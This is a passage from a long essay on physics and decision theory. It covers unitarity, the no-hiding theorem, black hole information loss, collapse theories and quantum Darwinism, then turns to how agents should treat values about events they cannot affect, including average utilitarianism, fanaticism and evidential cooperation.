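and the two states are exactly as easy to tell apart afterwards as they were before. A universe in which it rained on the battlefield and one in which it stayed dry had an inner product of zero that day. If both evolved unitarily, it is still zero now.

Two bits are enough to show how this fits with forgetting. A system contains a bit $b$, and its environment contains a bit set to 0. An operation swaps them:

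$$|b\rangle_S\,|0\rangle_E \;\to\; |0\rangle_S\,|b\rangle_E.$$

Anyone who has only the system finds a 0, whatever $b$ was. But the two possible final states of the pair are $|0\rangle|0\rangle$ and $|0\rangle|1\rangle$, whose inner product is $1 \times 0 = 0$, so someone with both bits can still determine $b$ with certainty. No unitary operation could leave both the system and the environment at 0 whatever $b$ was, because two different starting states would then have the same final state.

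The example also shows why erasing data releases heat. If $b$ was equally likely to be 0 or 1, the system's entropy falls from one bit to zero, and the environment's rises from zero to one bit. According to Landauer's principle, every process that erases a bit must move at least this much entropy into the environment. At temperature $T$, this releases at least $kT\ln 2$ of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, or about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. When the collector's slip of paper burns, the difference between one text and another moves into the smoke, heat and light.

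### Information hidden in correlations

The missing information can be in the correlations between the system and its environment, rather than in the environment alone. Neither the encrypted certificate nor its key provided any information about the painting, but together they answered the question. In *Quantum information cannot be completely hidden in correlations*, Braunstein and Pati asked whether an unknown quantum state can be hidden in this way, and proved that it can't. If a process takes in an arbitrary state $|\psi\rangle$ and leaves the system in a condition that doesn't depend on $|\psi\rangle$, their no-hiding theorem implies that the rest of the world contains the complete state. Someone who controlled the rest of the world could then recover $|\psi\rangle$ without touching the system.

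The proof starts from the final state of system and environment,

$$\sum_k \sqrt{p_k}\;|k\rangle_S\,|A_k(\psi)\rangle_E,$$

in which the system's states $|k\rangle$ and their probabilities $p_k$ are the same for every input. They have to stay the same for superpositions of inputs too. This is possible only if perfectly distinguishable inputs always lead to perfectly distinguishable environment states. A rotation of the environment alone can then turn each $|A_k(\psi)\rangle$ into $|q_k\rangle|\psi\rangle$, where $|q_k\rangle$ doesn't depend on the input, so $|\psi\rangle$ is in the environment as a separate piece. The result is also robust. If the system still depends on $|\psi\rangle$ to a small degree $\epsilon$, the amount of information that can be anywhere other than the environment is at most of order $\sqrt\epsilon$.

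*Experimental Test of Quantum No-Hiding Theorem* (2010) reports a test using nuclear magnetic resonance, and *Demonstration of the No-Hiding Theorem on the 5 Qubit IBM Quantum Computer* (2017) describes another. The second paper also states the assumption that the universe is a closed quantum system, without which the information could really be lost.

The theorem covers less than it may seem to, because whether it rained is a plain yes or no. The theorem applies only to processes that hide every superposition of yes and no as well. A single bit can hide in correlations, even in quantum theory. Let two particles be in one of the states

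$$|\Phi_\pm\rangle = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|00\rangle \pm |11\rangle\big),$$

where the sign is the bit. The two states have an inner product of zero, so someone with both particles can find out the sign. Someone with only one particle can't, because every measurement on it gives the same probabilities for either sign. Unitarity therefore guarantees that the world as a whole retains the answer to a yes-or-no question, but not that any particular part of it does.

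### Black holes

The best-known challenge to unitarity comes from Stephen Hawking, who calculated in the 1970s that black holes slowly radiate away their mass, and that the radiation does not depend on what fell in. Unruh and Wald (2017), in *Information Loss*, set out his argument and defend its conclusion. Each particle of the radiation is entangled with a partner inside the black hole, much as the two particles in $|\Phi_\pm\rangle$ are entangled. As the radiation carries energy away, negative energy flows into the black hole, which shrinks and finally vanishes, leaving the radiation entangled with partners that no longer exist.

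Physicists describe this as a change from a pure state to a mixed one. A pure state describes a system completely. Someone who has only part of an entangled system must use a mixed state, which leaves them uncertain. No unitary process turns a pure state of a closed system into a mixed one. *The Black Hole Information Problem* (2016) gives a simple example of such a change, in which one particle from each of $n$ entangled pairs falls into a black hole. Once the black hole has evaporated, the remaining particles have an entropy of $n \ln 2$, or $n$ bits, although the pairs had none at the start. Suppose someone had chosen a plus or minus sign for each pair. If Hawking was right, all $2^n$ choices leave the remaining particles in the same state, and nothing left by their lost partners could reveal the signs.

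Unruh and Wald think that black holes really do destroy information and that this breaks no fundamental law. The fields obey their usual equations everywhere, except perhaps at the singularity, and the interior acts as a sink. They compare it to an atom in a living room that emits a photon through the window. If the photon never hits anything, it is "lost forever" to the people in the room, and the room is left in a mixed state. *On the nature of the black hole information problem* (2025) likewise argues that such loss is consistent with quantum field theory. In both cases, the observers left behind cannot recover what was lost. But the photon still exists somewhere, so the universe as a whole keeps the trace, whereas the later universe keeps no trace of what falls into a black hole if it ends at a singularity.

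The main argument on the other side comes from counting states. A black hole's entropy seems to be $A/4G$ in suitable units, where $A$ is the area of its horizon and $G$ is the gravitational constant, so a small black hole can have only a few states. If the black hole and its radiation are together in a pure state, their entropies must be equal, so the radiation can't have more entropy than the shrinking black hole can have. If a black hole were made of ten quantum bits that left one at a time, the radiation would have an entropy of at most three bits after three had left. After eight had left, it would have at most two, because only two bits would remain inside for the radiation to be entangled with, and at the end it would have zero. This rise and fall is called the Page curve, after Don Page, and the turning point, about halfway through the evaporation, is the Page time. In Hawking's calculation,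 the radiation's entropy would instead keep rising, to eight bits and then ten.

In 2019 two groups, Geoff Penington working alone and Ahmed Almheiri with three colleagues, found a way to get the falling part of the curve out of gravity itself. Antonini, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An apologia for islands*, state the resulting rule for the entropy of the radiation $R$:

$$S(R) = \min_I\,\mathrm{ext}\left[\frac{\mathcal A(\partial I)}{4G} + S_{\mathrm{eff}}(R \cup I)\right].$$

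Here $I$ is a region of spacetime called an island, $\mathcal A(\partial I)$ is the area of its edge, and $S_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the entropy that Hawking's method would give for the radiation and the island together. We consider only islands whose total stays the same when the edge shifts slightly, and take the smallest total. Before the Page time there is no island, and the rule gives Hawking's result. Afterwards the island covers most of the black hole's interior, including nearly all the partner particles, so the second term almost vanishes. The total is then roughly the area of the horizon divided by $4G$, which shrinks to zero. Antonini and colleagues conclude that the interior isn't independent of the radiation, because operations on the island correspond to extremely complicated operations on the radiation.

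These calculations are good evidence for unitarity, but they give the radiation's entropy, not its detailed state, so they don't provide a practical way to recover information from it. Critics have argued that islands exist only in models where the graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity, effectively has a mass. Antonini and colleagues reply with several examples of islands in models where it has none.

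Physicists remain divided. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025) reports the views of people at a 2024 specialist conference. In *Big Mysteries Survey*, Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026) put the same question to 1,675 readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society.

| What happens to information that falls into a black hole? | Copenhagen | Big Mysteries |
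|---|---|---|
| The Hawking radiation preserves it | 27% | 30.5% |
| A remnant of the black hole preserves it | 26% | 23.7% |
| It is irretrievably lost | 22% | 18.8% |

Neither group was a random sample. Still, a majority of 53 or 54 percent for preservation is much narrower than popular accounts suggest, and nearly half of that majority believe in remnants. Unruh and Wald point out that if remnants can't interact with the outside world, the information in them is inaccessible and so effectively lost. Walleghem (2026), in *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, still ranks the problem among the most prominent and persistent in physics.

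### Theories in which quantum states collapse

Some physicists reject unitarity because measurements have single results, whereas unitary evolution seems to leave the measuring device in a superposition of all the possible results. Collapse theories solve this by adding to the Schrödinger equation a random process that reduces such superpositions to one outcome. According to *Nuclear Physics Mid Term Plan at LNGS* (2025), the most discussed of these theories are Continuous Spontaneous Localization and the Diósi-Penrose model, in which the collapse is related to gravity.

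A collapse can completely erase the difference between two pasts. Suppose a grain of dust is in one of the orthogonal states $(|\text{left}\rangle \pm |\text{right}\rangle)/\sqrt2$. Whichever sign the state has, an ideal collapse leaves the grain on the left half the time and on the right half the time, so the result provides no information about the sign. In standard quantum theory, the sign would be preserved in correlations between the grain and its surroundings.

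Nobody cares about the sign of a dust grain's state, and collapse theories don't erase facts about battles or rainstorms as directly as they erase that sign, since they are designed to give large objects definite positions. But the only record of an old event may eventually be in the kind of delicate correlation that collapse destroys, and these theories don't guarantee that the record will survive.

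Experiments can test these theories because the random process would jostle charged particles and make them emit faint radiation. A 2021 search at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy found no sign of the radiation that the standard Diósi-Penrose model predicts. The result implies that the model's adjustable length, $R_0$, must be greater than $5.4 \times 10^{-11}$ metres. The natural choice for $R_0$, the quantum spread of an atomic nucleus, is about a tenth of that, so the experiment excluded the simplest version of the model. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026) adds that later searches have strengthened the limit, but that the limit applies to only one kind of random process and leaves other gravity-related theories open.

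*Ultracoherent self-assembled diamond nanomechanics reveals superfluid dynamics* (2025) gives a current upper limit of about $10^{-11}$ for the collapse rate in Continuous Spontaneous Localization. This limit does not rule out the original collapse theory, but a future diamond device might reach $10^{-17}$, slightly below the rate that theory proposes.

Only 6.5% of the people Afshordi and colleagues polled thought a collapse theory was most likely to be right. But 35.7% chose the Copenhagen interpretation, which the questionnaire described as the view that a wavefunction "collapses to one state when an object is measured". Anyone who takes that description literally denies, as collapse theorists do, that the universe always evolves unitarily.

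### Why present data may not fix one past

Even if every difference survives, present evidence may not pick out a single past. In *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History*, Hartle treats the universe as a closed quantum system and finds that predicting the future requires knowing only the present state, meaning the part of the quantum state that fits present data, while inferring the past also requires knowing the universe's initial state.

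If an atom starts in an equal superposition of "up" and "down" and a detector records "up", the superposition can't be recovered from that result alone. Running the Schrödinger equation backwards from an atom that is up and a detector that reads "up" gives an atom that was up all along, which is wrong. The calculation also needs the part of the quantum state in which the detector reads "down". If there is no collapse, that part still exists as another branch of the universe, but nobody who saw "up" can examine it in practice. So the trace that unitarity guarantees may be spread over branches that no single observer can bring together.

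Hartle also argues that the same data can be compatible with several pasts that don't fit together. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, an atom's decay would kill a cat. If the cat is alive now, we can infer that the atom almost certainly didn't decay. But if we describe the past in terms of different quantities, we can infer with certainty that the cat was in a superposition of alive and dead. Each inference is valid within its own description, but no description in quantum theory contains both.

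It can even become impossible to assign probabilities to past events. In one of Hartle's examples, a magnet splits a beam of atoms in two according to their spin, and the beams later recombine. While the beams are apart, one can assign probabilities to an atom's possible spins. Given some later data about the recombined beam, one can no longer assign probabilities to which spin the atom had earlier, because the alternatives interfere.

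The familiar past of planets and people doesn't become uncertain in this way, because their surroundings prevent alternative histories from interfering with each other. Hartle gives the example of a millimetre-sized dust grain in intergalactic space, which about $10^{11}$ photons of background radiation hit every second. If the grain is in a superposition of two places a millimetre apart, the photons make the two places distinguishable within about a nanosecond. To make that past uncertain again, someone would have to collect every photon, and they have all left at the speed of light.

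### Traces that nobody can reach

The light that left the Battle of Hastings in October 1066 is now about 960 light years away, and nobody can overtake it. A little might return if it hit something reflective, but most will not. A commenter on *Belief in the Implied Invisible* suggests that someone with infinite computing power who wanted to know exactly what to believe about a particular brontosaurus's lunch 123 million years ago would have to take an escaped photon into account. That person would need to know the photon's location and state, which no one on Earth can find out once it has crossed a permanent event horizon.

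Information can also be physically available but take too long to decode. *Quantum Computation vs. Firewalls* (2013) argues that the time to decode a black hole's radiation grows exponentially with the black hole's entropy. A black hole with the mass of the Sun takes about $10^{67}$ years to evaporate, but *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016) estimates that decoding its radiation would take more like $2^{10^{67}}$ years. The estimate relies on an idealized model and on the unproved assumption that certain problems are hard even for quantum computers. According to *The Python's Lunch* (2019), recovering a diary thrown into an old black hole would probably be exponentially hard too.

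Whether a distinction is idle can depend on whether its trace is out of reach or only hard to decode. If the only trace of an event is beyond the horizon, nothing that someone who stays on Earth does can reveal it, so the distinction is exactly idle. If the trace is in radiation that nobody has time to decode, some sequence of operations would reveal it, so the distinction is idle only if the definition is limited to operations an observer could complete.

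### Facts with many records

Most facts that people agree about have left traces in many places. Two people can both see where a tree is because different photons bounce off it into each person's eyes. In Wojciech Zurek's theory of quantum Darwinism, a property of an object is objective if many separate fragments of its environment each carry a record of it, so that many observers can find it out independently without disturbing the object.

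The theory also explains which differences leave such records. Let an object with two possible values interact with $N$ particles of its environment, each of which makes a perfect copy:

$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|0\rangle|0\rangle^{\otimes N} \pm |1\rangle|1\rangle^{\otimes N}\big),$$

where $|0\rangle^{\otimes N}$ means that all $N$ particles are in state 0. Any single particle is enough to learn whether the value is 0 or 1. But to learn the sign, an observer needs the object and all $N$ particles. If one photon escapes, the value still has $N-1$ records and the sign has none, although the complete state is still different for plus and minus.

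In *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits*, Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025) built a small version of this. Two superconducting quantum bits represented the object and ten others the photons in its environment. Each photon bit interacted with the object but not with the other photon bits. The interactions were random, so most of the copies were imperfect. The researchers measured the environment and worked out the object's state for each result. As they increased the environment from two bits to six and then ten, these states clustered more tightly around the two values.

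In calculations for a ten-bit environment, fragments of two, five and eight bits each provided about one bit of information about the object, which is all there is to know about its value. More information became available only when a fragment included almost the whole environment. A second experiment, with nine quantum bits, measured the shared information directly and also disturbed the environment to test how robust the records were.

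*Quantum Darwinism through apparatus-mediated environmental recording* (2026) lists earlier experiments with photons and with a defect in diamond that interacts with nearby atomic nuclei. *Environment Alignment and Redundant Record Formation in Imperfect-CNOT Quantum Darwinism* (2026) points out that the level stretch in the amount of information is not conclusive by itself, because shared information can include purely quantum correlations. A stricter test requires each fragment to distinguish the object's values, and the fragments to be independent of one another once the value is known. These two requirements closely resemble the redundancy and mediation conditions for natural latents.

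A well-recorded fact can still become traceless. Rain at Hastings would have affected an enormous number of photons, and anyone there could have seen it. But some of those photons would have flown into space, and others would have warmed the ground, where their effect would soon have spread over a vast number of molecules. Many records make a fact easy to discover at the time and hard to erase deliberately, but each record can still disperse or escape. The theory also doesn't support Łukasiewicz's view that a fact stops being a fact when its last trace disappears, since the theory only explains how observers come to agree.

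### Which loss makes a quotient merge two histories

Let $w$ and $w'$ be two possible present states of the universe with different pasts, and let $A$ be everything in the present that could still affect what a given observer sees. Write $\rho_A(w)$ for the mixed state that describes $A$ alone when the universe is in state $w$. It can easily happen that

$$\langle w|w'\rangle = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \rho_A(w) = \rho_A(w').$$

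The first equation means that the two pasts leave the universe as a whole in perfectly distinguishable states. The second means that nothing the observer does can reveal a difference, because every measurement on $A$ has the same outcome probabilities for both pasts. The pair $|\Phi_\pm\rangle$ satisfies both equations if one of its particles has crossed a permanent horizon. The universe can therefore conserve all information even though an observer inside it permanently loses access to some of it.

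A predictive quotient depends only on the second equation. It merges the two histories even if evolution is unitary, and it would keep them separate if $A$ still differed between them, even in a universe that destroyed information elsewhere. A proof that black holes preserve information would not restore any distinction to the quotient unless the information came out somewhere the observer could use it.

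Few events on Earth are likely to satisfy the second equation, though. Someone who secretly exchanges a painting and its replica also pushes air around, warms the floor and leaves slightly different vibrations in the walls. Not all of that escapes into space. The difference in $\rho_A$ soon becomes far too small and scattered for any instrument to detect, but it is probably not zero, so by the strict definition the swap isn't idle. The same goes for the forgotten massacre. Only a model of limited precision would merge such histories, as with the badly faded slip of paper.

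## Distinctions that no action can affect

Nobody alive today can prevent a massacre that happened a thousand years ago or help anyone who now lives beyond the event horizon. An agent might therefore drop such matters from its utility function. It would keep its values about everything it can influence, so it would apparently make the same decisions as before with less to keep track of.

### When an unaffected value cancels

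This reasoning is correct in one important case. Let $a$ be the state of everything the agent can affect and $b$ the state of everything else, and let utility be a sum, $U = u(a) + v(b)$. Suppose that the agent's action $d$ makes no difference to the probabilities of $b$, so that $P(b \mid d) = P(b)$. Then

$$E[U \mid d] = \sum_a P(a \mid d)\,u(a) + \sum_b P(b)\,v(b).$$

The second sum is the same whatever the agent does, so it disappears from the comparison with any other action $d'$:

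$$E[U \mid d] - E[U \mid d'] = \sum_a \big[P(a \mid d) - P(a \mid d')\big]\,u(a).$$

Someone might believe that a trillion happy people live beyond the horizon, or a trillion miserable ones. Either way, saving three lives here is better than saving two, and by the same amount.

The term $v$ cancels even if the two parts of the world are correlated, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. For example, an unknown fact of biology might determine both whether a new treatment works here and how many people are healthy in distant galaxies. But the proof fails if utility isn't a sum, if the agent judges risks by a rule other than expected utility, or if its own choice is evidence about $b$. The agent may also be wrong about what it can affect.

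### Average welfare and the Egyptology objection

Utility isn't a sum if the value of what happens here depends on what happens elsewhere. Suppose someone thinks it matters most that intelligent life exists somewhere in the universe. How much they should sacrifice to preserve it on Earth then depends on whether it exists in other galaxies, although nothing they do will change that.

Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, is the best-known view of this kind. Suppose 10,000 people live somewhere unreachable, and we can add 1,000 people with a welfare of 5. If the unreachable people have a welfare of 4, the average rises to $45{,}000/11{,}000 \approx 4.09$, so adding the new people is an improvement. If the unreachable people have a welfare of 6, the average falls to $65{,}000/11{,}000 \approx 5.91$, so it makes things worse. In general,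 adding $n$ people with average welfare $x$ to $N$ people with average welfare $z$ changes the average by

$$\frac{n\,(x - z)}{n + N}.$$

If two options add the same number of people, the one with higher total welfare also has higher average welfare, no matter who else exists. So the welfare of unreachable people affects an average utilitarian's ranking only when the options lead to different numbers of people.

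On the average view, a couple deciding whether to have a child would need to know how good life was in ancient Egypt. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson credits this objection to Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit in the early 1980s and agrees that the implication is absurd.

It is not always absurd for a choice to depend on the distant past, however. Wilkinson notes that if fulfilling people's desires is good for them, whether to light a candle in an ancient Roman general's tomb can depend on whether he wanted candles there. Someone who keeps a promise to a dead friend reasons similarly. But the general and the friend each wanted something from the person choosing, whereas the ancient Egyptians had no stake in whether the couple have a child.

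The objection relies on separability. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, state this principle for populations $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ as follows: $X$ together with $Z$ is better than $Y$ together with $Z$ if and only if $X$ is better than $Y$. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, obeys this principle, but average utilitarianism doesn't.

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed a narrower requirement in 1995, independence of the utilities of the dead. Under it, a ranking of options should not depend on how well off people were if their lives are over and are the same in every option. Together with their other axioms, this leads to a version of critical-level utilitarianism, in which each life counts toward the total according to how far its welfare is above or below a fixed level. Rankings in their framework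 don't depend on when people live, so a rule about the dead applies to everyone.

### Large background populations

Tarsney and Thomas proved that average utilitarianism comes to resemble critical-level utilitarianism when there are enough people whom nobody can affect. The critical level is the average welfare of those people.

Suppose the choice is between adding 1,000 people with a welfare of 5 and adding 10 people with a welfare of 9. If nobody else exists, an average utilitarian prefers the 10. Now suppose there are also $N$ unreachable people with an average welfare of 4. The larger group exceeds that level by 1,000 units in total and the smaller group by 50. By Tarsney and Thomas's formula, the average utilitarian agrees with the critical-level view and prefers the 1,000 whenever

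$$N > \frac{1000 \times 50 - 10 \times 1000}{1000 - 50} \approx 42.1.$$

So 43 unreachable people are enough to reverse the choice.

The real background population is much larger than that. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively assume that 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any time since the dinosaurs died out and that a tenth of them died each year. That gives at least $6.6 \times 10^{17}$ past mammals, compared with fewer than $10^{10}$ people alive now. Counting all vertebrates over the past 500 million years gives at least $5 \times 10^{20}$. Prehistoric fish should therefore concern an average utilitarian more than the ancient Egyptians do. The universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we can reach, so if life is common, more than 99% of all life is beyond our influence.

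These lives can matter greatly to decisions about the future. In one of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, $10^{10}$ people are alive with an average welfare of 1, and the background population has an average welfare of 0. A catastrophe with a probability of 50% would prevent $10^{17}$ future people with an average welfare of 2 from existing. We can use their figures to calculate how much average welfare the present generation should give up, according to average utilitarianism, to make the catastrophe less likely by one chance in a billion.

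| Size of the background population | Loss of average welfare worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.000000002 |
| $10^{13}$ | 0.000004 |
| $10^{20}$ | 0.02 |

The acceptable sacrifice grows by a factor of ten million because of lives that nobody can change. With no background population, the future people would largely determine the average anyway, so adding more of them hardly raises it. Each additional happy person raises the average by about the same small amount when the background population is very large.

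The Egyptology objection still applies even if the background population is large, because the critical level depends on how well that population fared. If most of its members were small animals that died young, Tarsney and Thomas think average welfare is probably close to zero and may be negative. If most belong to advanced alien civilizations, the average could have almost any value.

### Counting only those we can affect

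An average utilitarian could instead average only over people in the future light cone of the choice. This is a version of the proposal to drop whatever no action can affect. Tarsney and Thomas show that averaging this way can make two people with identical values work against each other.

Two people, Anna and Ben, choose in turn. Anna can create either one person with a welfare of 0, who will be dead by the time Ben chooses, or one person with a welfare of −1, who will live in Ben's time. Ben will then create either three people with a welfare of 5 each or one with a welfare of 6.

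If Anna creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that life because it is over. He creates the one person at 6, which gives an average of 3 by Anna's count. If she creates the person at −1, Ben has to include that person in his average. He then creates the three people at 5, because that gives an average of 3.5, while creating the one person at 6 would give 2.5. Anna prefers 3.5 to 3, so she creates the person at −1.

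Anna and Ben would both have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three people at 5. The average would have been 3.75 by Anna's count and 5 by Ben's. They miss this outcome because Ben stops counting a life that Anna still counts.

Counting lives that we can't affect also has a drawback, because it can let others manipulate us. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian. The two galaxies can exchange messages but can't otherwise interact. To make people in the Milky Way act like total utilitarians, the Andromedans create a vast number of small animals whose welfare is almost zero, and send proof. The plan works because the average welfare of the background population is now close to zero. Tarsney and Thomas don't think this is a strong objection, since nearly every agent is open to some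 form of exploitation. But the Andromedans could not have manipulated anyone in this way whose values were separable.

### Uncertainty about what lies in the background

Even if value is a sum, an agent might not simply maximize its expected total. A cautious agent might refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of ending one. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) shows that uncertainty about the rest of the world can make this refusal irrational.

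The argument uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely as the other to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Almost all decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option. Taken alone, the gamble doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is certain to avoid a loss.

But the total value of the world also includes everything the agent can't affect, and the agent is unsure how much that is worth. Suppose its uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with a probability density that falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 10 lives' worth of value away from zero. The chances of reaching three different totals are then as follows.

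| Total value, in lives | Chance of at least this much if the agent does nothing | Chance if it takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| 20 | 6.8% | 7.2% |

The gamble is better at every other level as well. Winning lifts the total past a given level if the background falls up to two lives short of it, and losing drops the total below that level if the background exceeds it by less than one life. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the gamble dominates if the probability density never changes by more than a factor of two over any stretch of three lives. Here it changes by at most a factor of 1.35.

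Stochastic dominance would permit an agent to refuse the gamble if it had dropped distant lives from its utility function, because it would then face only a gain of two or a loss of one. An agent that still counts distant lives has to accept, even though the gamble doesn't affect any of them.

Tarsney proposes that an option is rational if and only if no other option dominates it. If the background uncertainty is wide enough and extreme values are not too improbable, this rule agrees with expected value in ordinary cases. It is more lenient about long shots. Suppose you can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 million, which has ten times the expected value. With a Laplace background, the long shot dominates only if the density takes at least about a million lives to fall by a factor of 2.7. For the gamble in the table, about two lives would be enough.

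### Wilkinson's argument for fanaticism

Wilkinson uses the same mathematics to defend fanaticism, the view that any chance of a large enough prize, however small, is better than a modest certain benefit. If a long shot has a higher expected value than a safe option, then for some possible state of uncertainty about ancient Egypt, the long shot together with the events in Egypt dominates the safe option together with those events, and so is better. But uncertainty about Egypt shouldn't affect the ranking of two unrelated options, so the long shot must also be better without it.

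Someone who rejects fanaticism but accepts stochastic dominance has to let their ranking of options depend on what they believe about ancient Egypt, even though no action can change what happened there. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) counts this among the severe problems with rejecting fanaticism, whereas Tarsney accepts that background uncertainty can change what rationality requires.

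The dependence Tarsney accepts seems milder than the average utilitarian's. Background uncertainty can turn a permissible option into a required one, but it can never make an option dominate one that has a higher expected value. News about the background can therefore make caution irrational, or permissible again, but it can't make the gamble in the table irrational. For an average utilitarian, by contrast, news about unreachable people can turn a good act into a bad one.

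Separability also has problems when it covers risky options. Russell (2021) showed in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that the unrestricted principle contradicts stochastic dominance if prizes can be arbitrarily large. Wilkinson's version of the proof uses the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on.

Let $H$ be an option that plays this game if a coin lands heads and pays nothing if it lands tails, and let $T$ do the reverse. The two are equally good. Now suppose a distant galaxy receives the payoff of $H$, from the same coin and the same game. If we choose $H$ here, the total is 0 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. If we choose $T$ here, the total is 2 with probability 1/2, and the other probabilities are the same. $T$ is now strictly better, which violates separability,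 the principle that adding the same thing to two equally good options leaves them equally good.

In this example, what happens in the distant galaxy is correlated with what happens here. Wilkinson therefore restricts separability to backgrounds that are independent of the options, which is enough for the argument about Egypt. To defend the restricted principle, he points out that however events in Egypt turned out, the choice is between the same two options with the same constant added to both. This is a good reason to ignore Egypt if only differences in value matter. Someone who is cautious about how the whole world turns out may still disagree.

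A commenter on *Introduction to expected value fanaticism* suggests removing whatever is the same under every option, then comparing the remaining differences with a rule that limits how much any prize can count. This would avoid both fanaticism and the Egyptology problem. But as the commenter admits, it violates stochastic dominance. In some cases it would recommend the safe option even though the long shot gave a better chance of reaching every level of total value. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney suggests a compromise in which agents may have incomplete preferences that neither require nor forbid long shots.

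People who maximize the expected sum of value can ignore this debate if $v$ has a finite expected value, because the cancellation proof still applies to them. Some distributions, including the Cauchy distribution that Tarsney uses in his illustrations, have tails so heavy that no expected value exists. If $v$ had one of these distributions, the proof would subtract one undefined quantity from another, so the agent would have to compare the options directly by their differences.

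### When a choice is evidence about distant people

The proof also assumes that the probabilities of $b$ are the same for every action, and decision theorists disagree about which probabilities matter. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of $b$ given that the agent chooses $d$. In causal decision theory, only the effects of choosing $d$ matter. The two theories differ if distant people reason the same way as the agent, because the agent's choice is then evidence about theirs.

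Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that this gives people a reason to cooperate with others they can never contact. Suppose Dana can spend a day on her favourite project, worth 3 units to her, or on a compromise that is worth 2 to her but also serves other people's values. Beyond the horizon, 100 people with different values face the same kind of choice. Their favourite projects are worth nothing to Dana, but each of their compromises is worth 1 unit to her. She should expect 60 of them to compromise if she does, and 50 if she doesn't.

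An evidential reasoner compares $2 + 60 = 62$ with $3 + 50 = 53$ and chooses the compromise. The value of what happens beyond the horizon doesn't cancel out of the comparison, although Dana can't influence it. The choices of people there can still be predictively idle for her, because predictive idleness is defined by comparing what she would observe under a fixed policy, not by what her choice is evidence for.

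A causal theorist would reply that some definite number $k$ of those people will choose the compromise whatever Dana does. Her own project is therefore worth $3 + k$ and the compromise $2 + k$, so her own project is better by one unit for every $k$. Choosing the compromise would give her better news about distant people, but it would not improve anything for them.

An evidential reasoner can answer that Dana gets 3 units if all 101 people accept the causal argument and 102 if they all reject it. The causal theorist can agree that it would be good if everyone were inclined to compromise, but Dana's choice doesn't give anyone else that inclination. The two disagree about what makes a choice rational, so better information about the distant people wouldn't settle the disagreement.

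Once Dana knows her own reasons, she may learn little more from her final choice about how similar people choose. But even a small correlation can be enough if there are many such people. With 100, the compromise is the better choice on the evidential view if choosing it raises the probability that each one cooperates by more than one percentage point. With a million, the increase only has to exceed one ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

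### Discarding a value too early

An agent's belief that it can't affect something comes from its model of the world, and the model may be wrong. In 1900 nobody could change an asteroid's path, but in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the orbit of one by crashing into it. The cosmological event horizon may also not be permanent, in which case a signal from Earth could eventually reach galaxies that now seem out of range.

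Suppose an agent can save one unit of effort by deleting its values about a distant region. It thinks there is a 1% chance that it will one day be able to help people there, and by its present values that help would be worth 1,000 units. Deleting the values therefore has an expected loss of 10 units, ten times what it saves.

The agent couldn't correct this mistake later. Its remaining utility function, $u(a)$, is compatible with every possible $v(b)$, so nothing in it shows whether the agent used to want the distant people to flourish. The agent wouldn't regard the deletion as a mistake, because helping those people would be worth nothing by its new values. To recover its old values, it would need a copy of the original function or someone who remembered it.

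This argument is weaker for the past, because it is very unlikely that better physics will enable anyone to prevent an old massacre. But physics isn't the only thing that can change. An agent whose utility is not a sum can also lose something by discarding $b$, even if $b$ stays out of reach. If $b$ is independent of what happens here, the agent can replace its utility function by an average,

$$\bar u(a) = \sum_b P(b)\,U(a,b),$$

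and make the same choices as before. In the earlier example, suppose the unreachable people are equally likely to have a welfare of 4 or 6. Adding the 1,000 people then has an expected effect of zero on the average. If the agent later finds evidence that makes a welfare of 4 three times as likely as 6, adding them should raise the expected average by about 0.045. An agent that kept only $\bar u$ would still be indifferent, because the average has the old probabilities built into it.

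### Why choices cannot reveal these values

The cancellation proof implies that watching what a person does can't always reveal all their values. Suppose three people have the same values about everything within reach. One hopes that everyone in distant galaxies flourishes, another doesn't care, and the third hopes that everyone there is miserable. If their values are sums, and if nothing they do affects those galaxies or is evidence about them, all three will make the same choices all their lives.

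In *The Pointers Problem*, under the heading "People I Will Never Meet", Wentworth argues that an agent's choices don't reveal how much it values the happiness of people it can't influence. This is true even if the agent reasons perfectly and has no biases, so the problem is separate from the one economists and psychologists often warn about, that people's biases make it hard to infer their values from their behaviour.

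The problem remains even when the value of nearby lives depends on distant ones. An average utilitarian's choices depend on how well off the unreachable people are, but they don't reveal what she wants for those people. Someone who cares only about how much the people she adds raise or lower the average would always make the same choices, because the two utility functions differ only by the average welfare of the unreachable people, which neither person can change. Yet the average utilitarian wants the unreachable people to be happy, while the other person would rather they were miserable, because the people she adds would then raise the average by more. In general, adding a function of $b$ alone to $U(a,b)$ changes no choices, so choices cannot show whether such a term is present.

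*How path dependent are human values* asks about a different group of variables that have no causal effect on anything we observe. People's choices can reveal how they value some of these variables. Someone who buys better life support for the departing colonists shows that she cares what happens to them, although she will never see the result.

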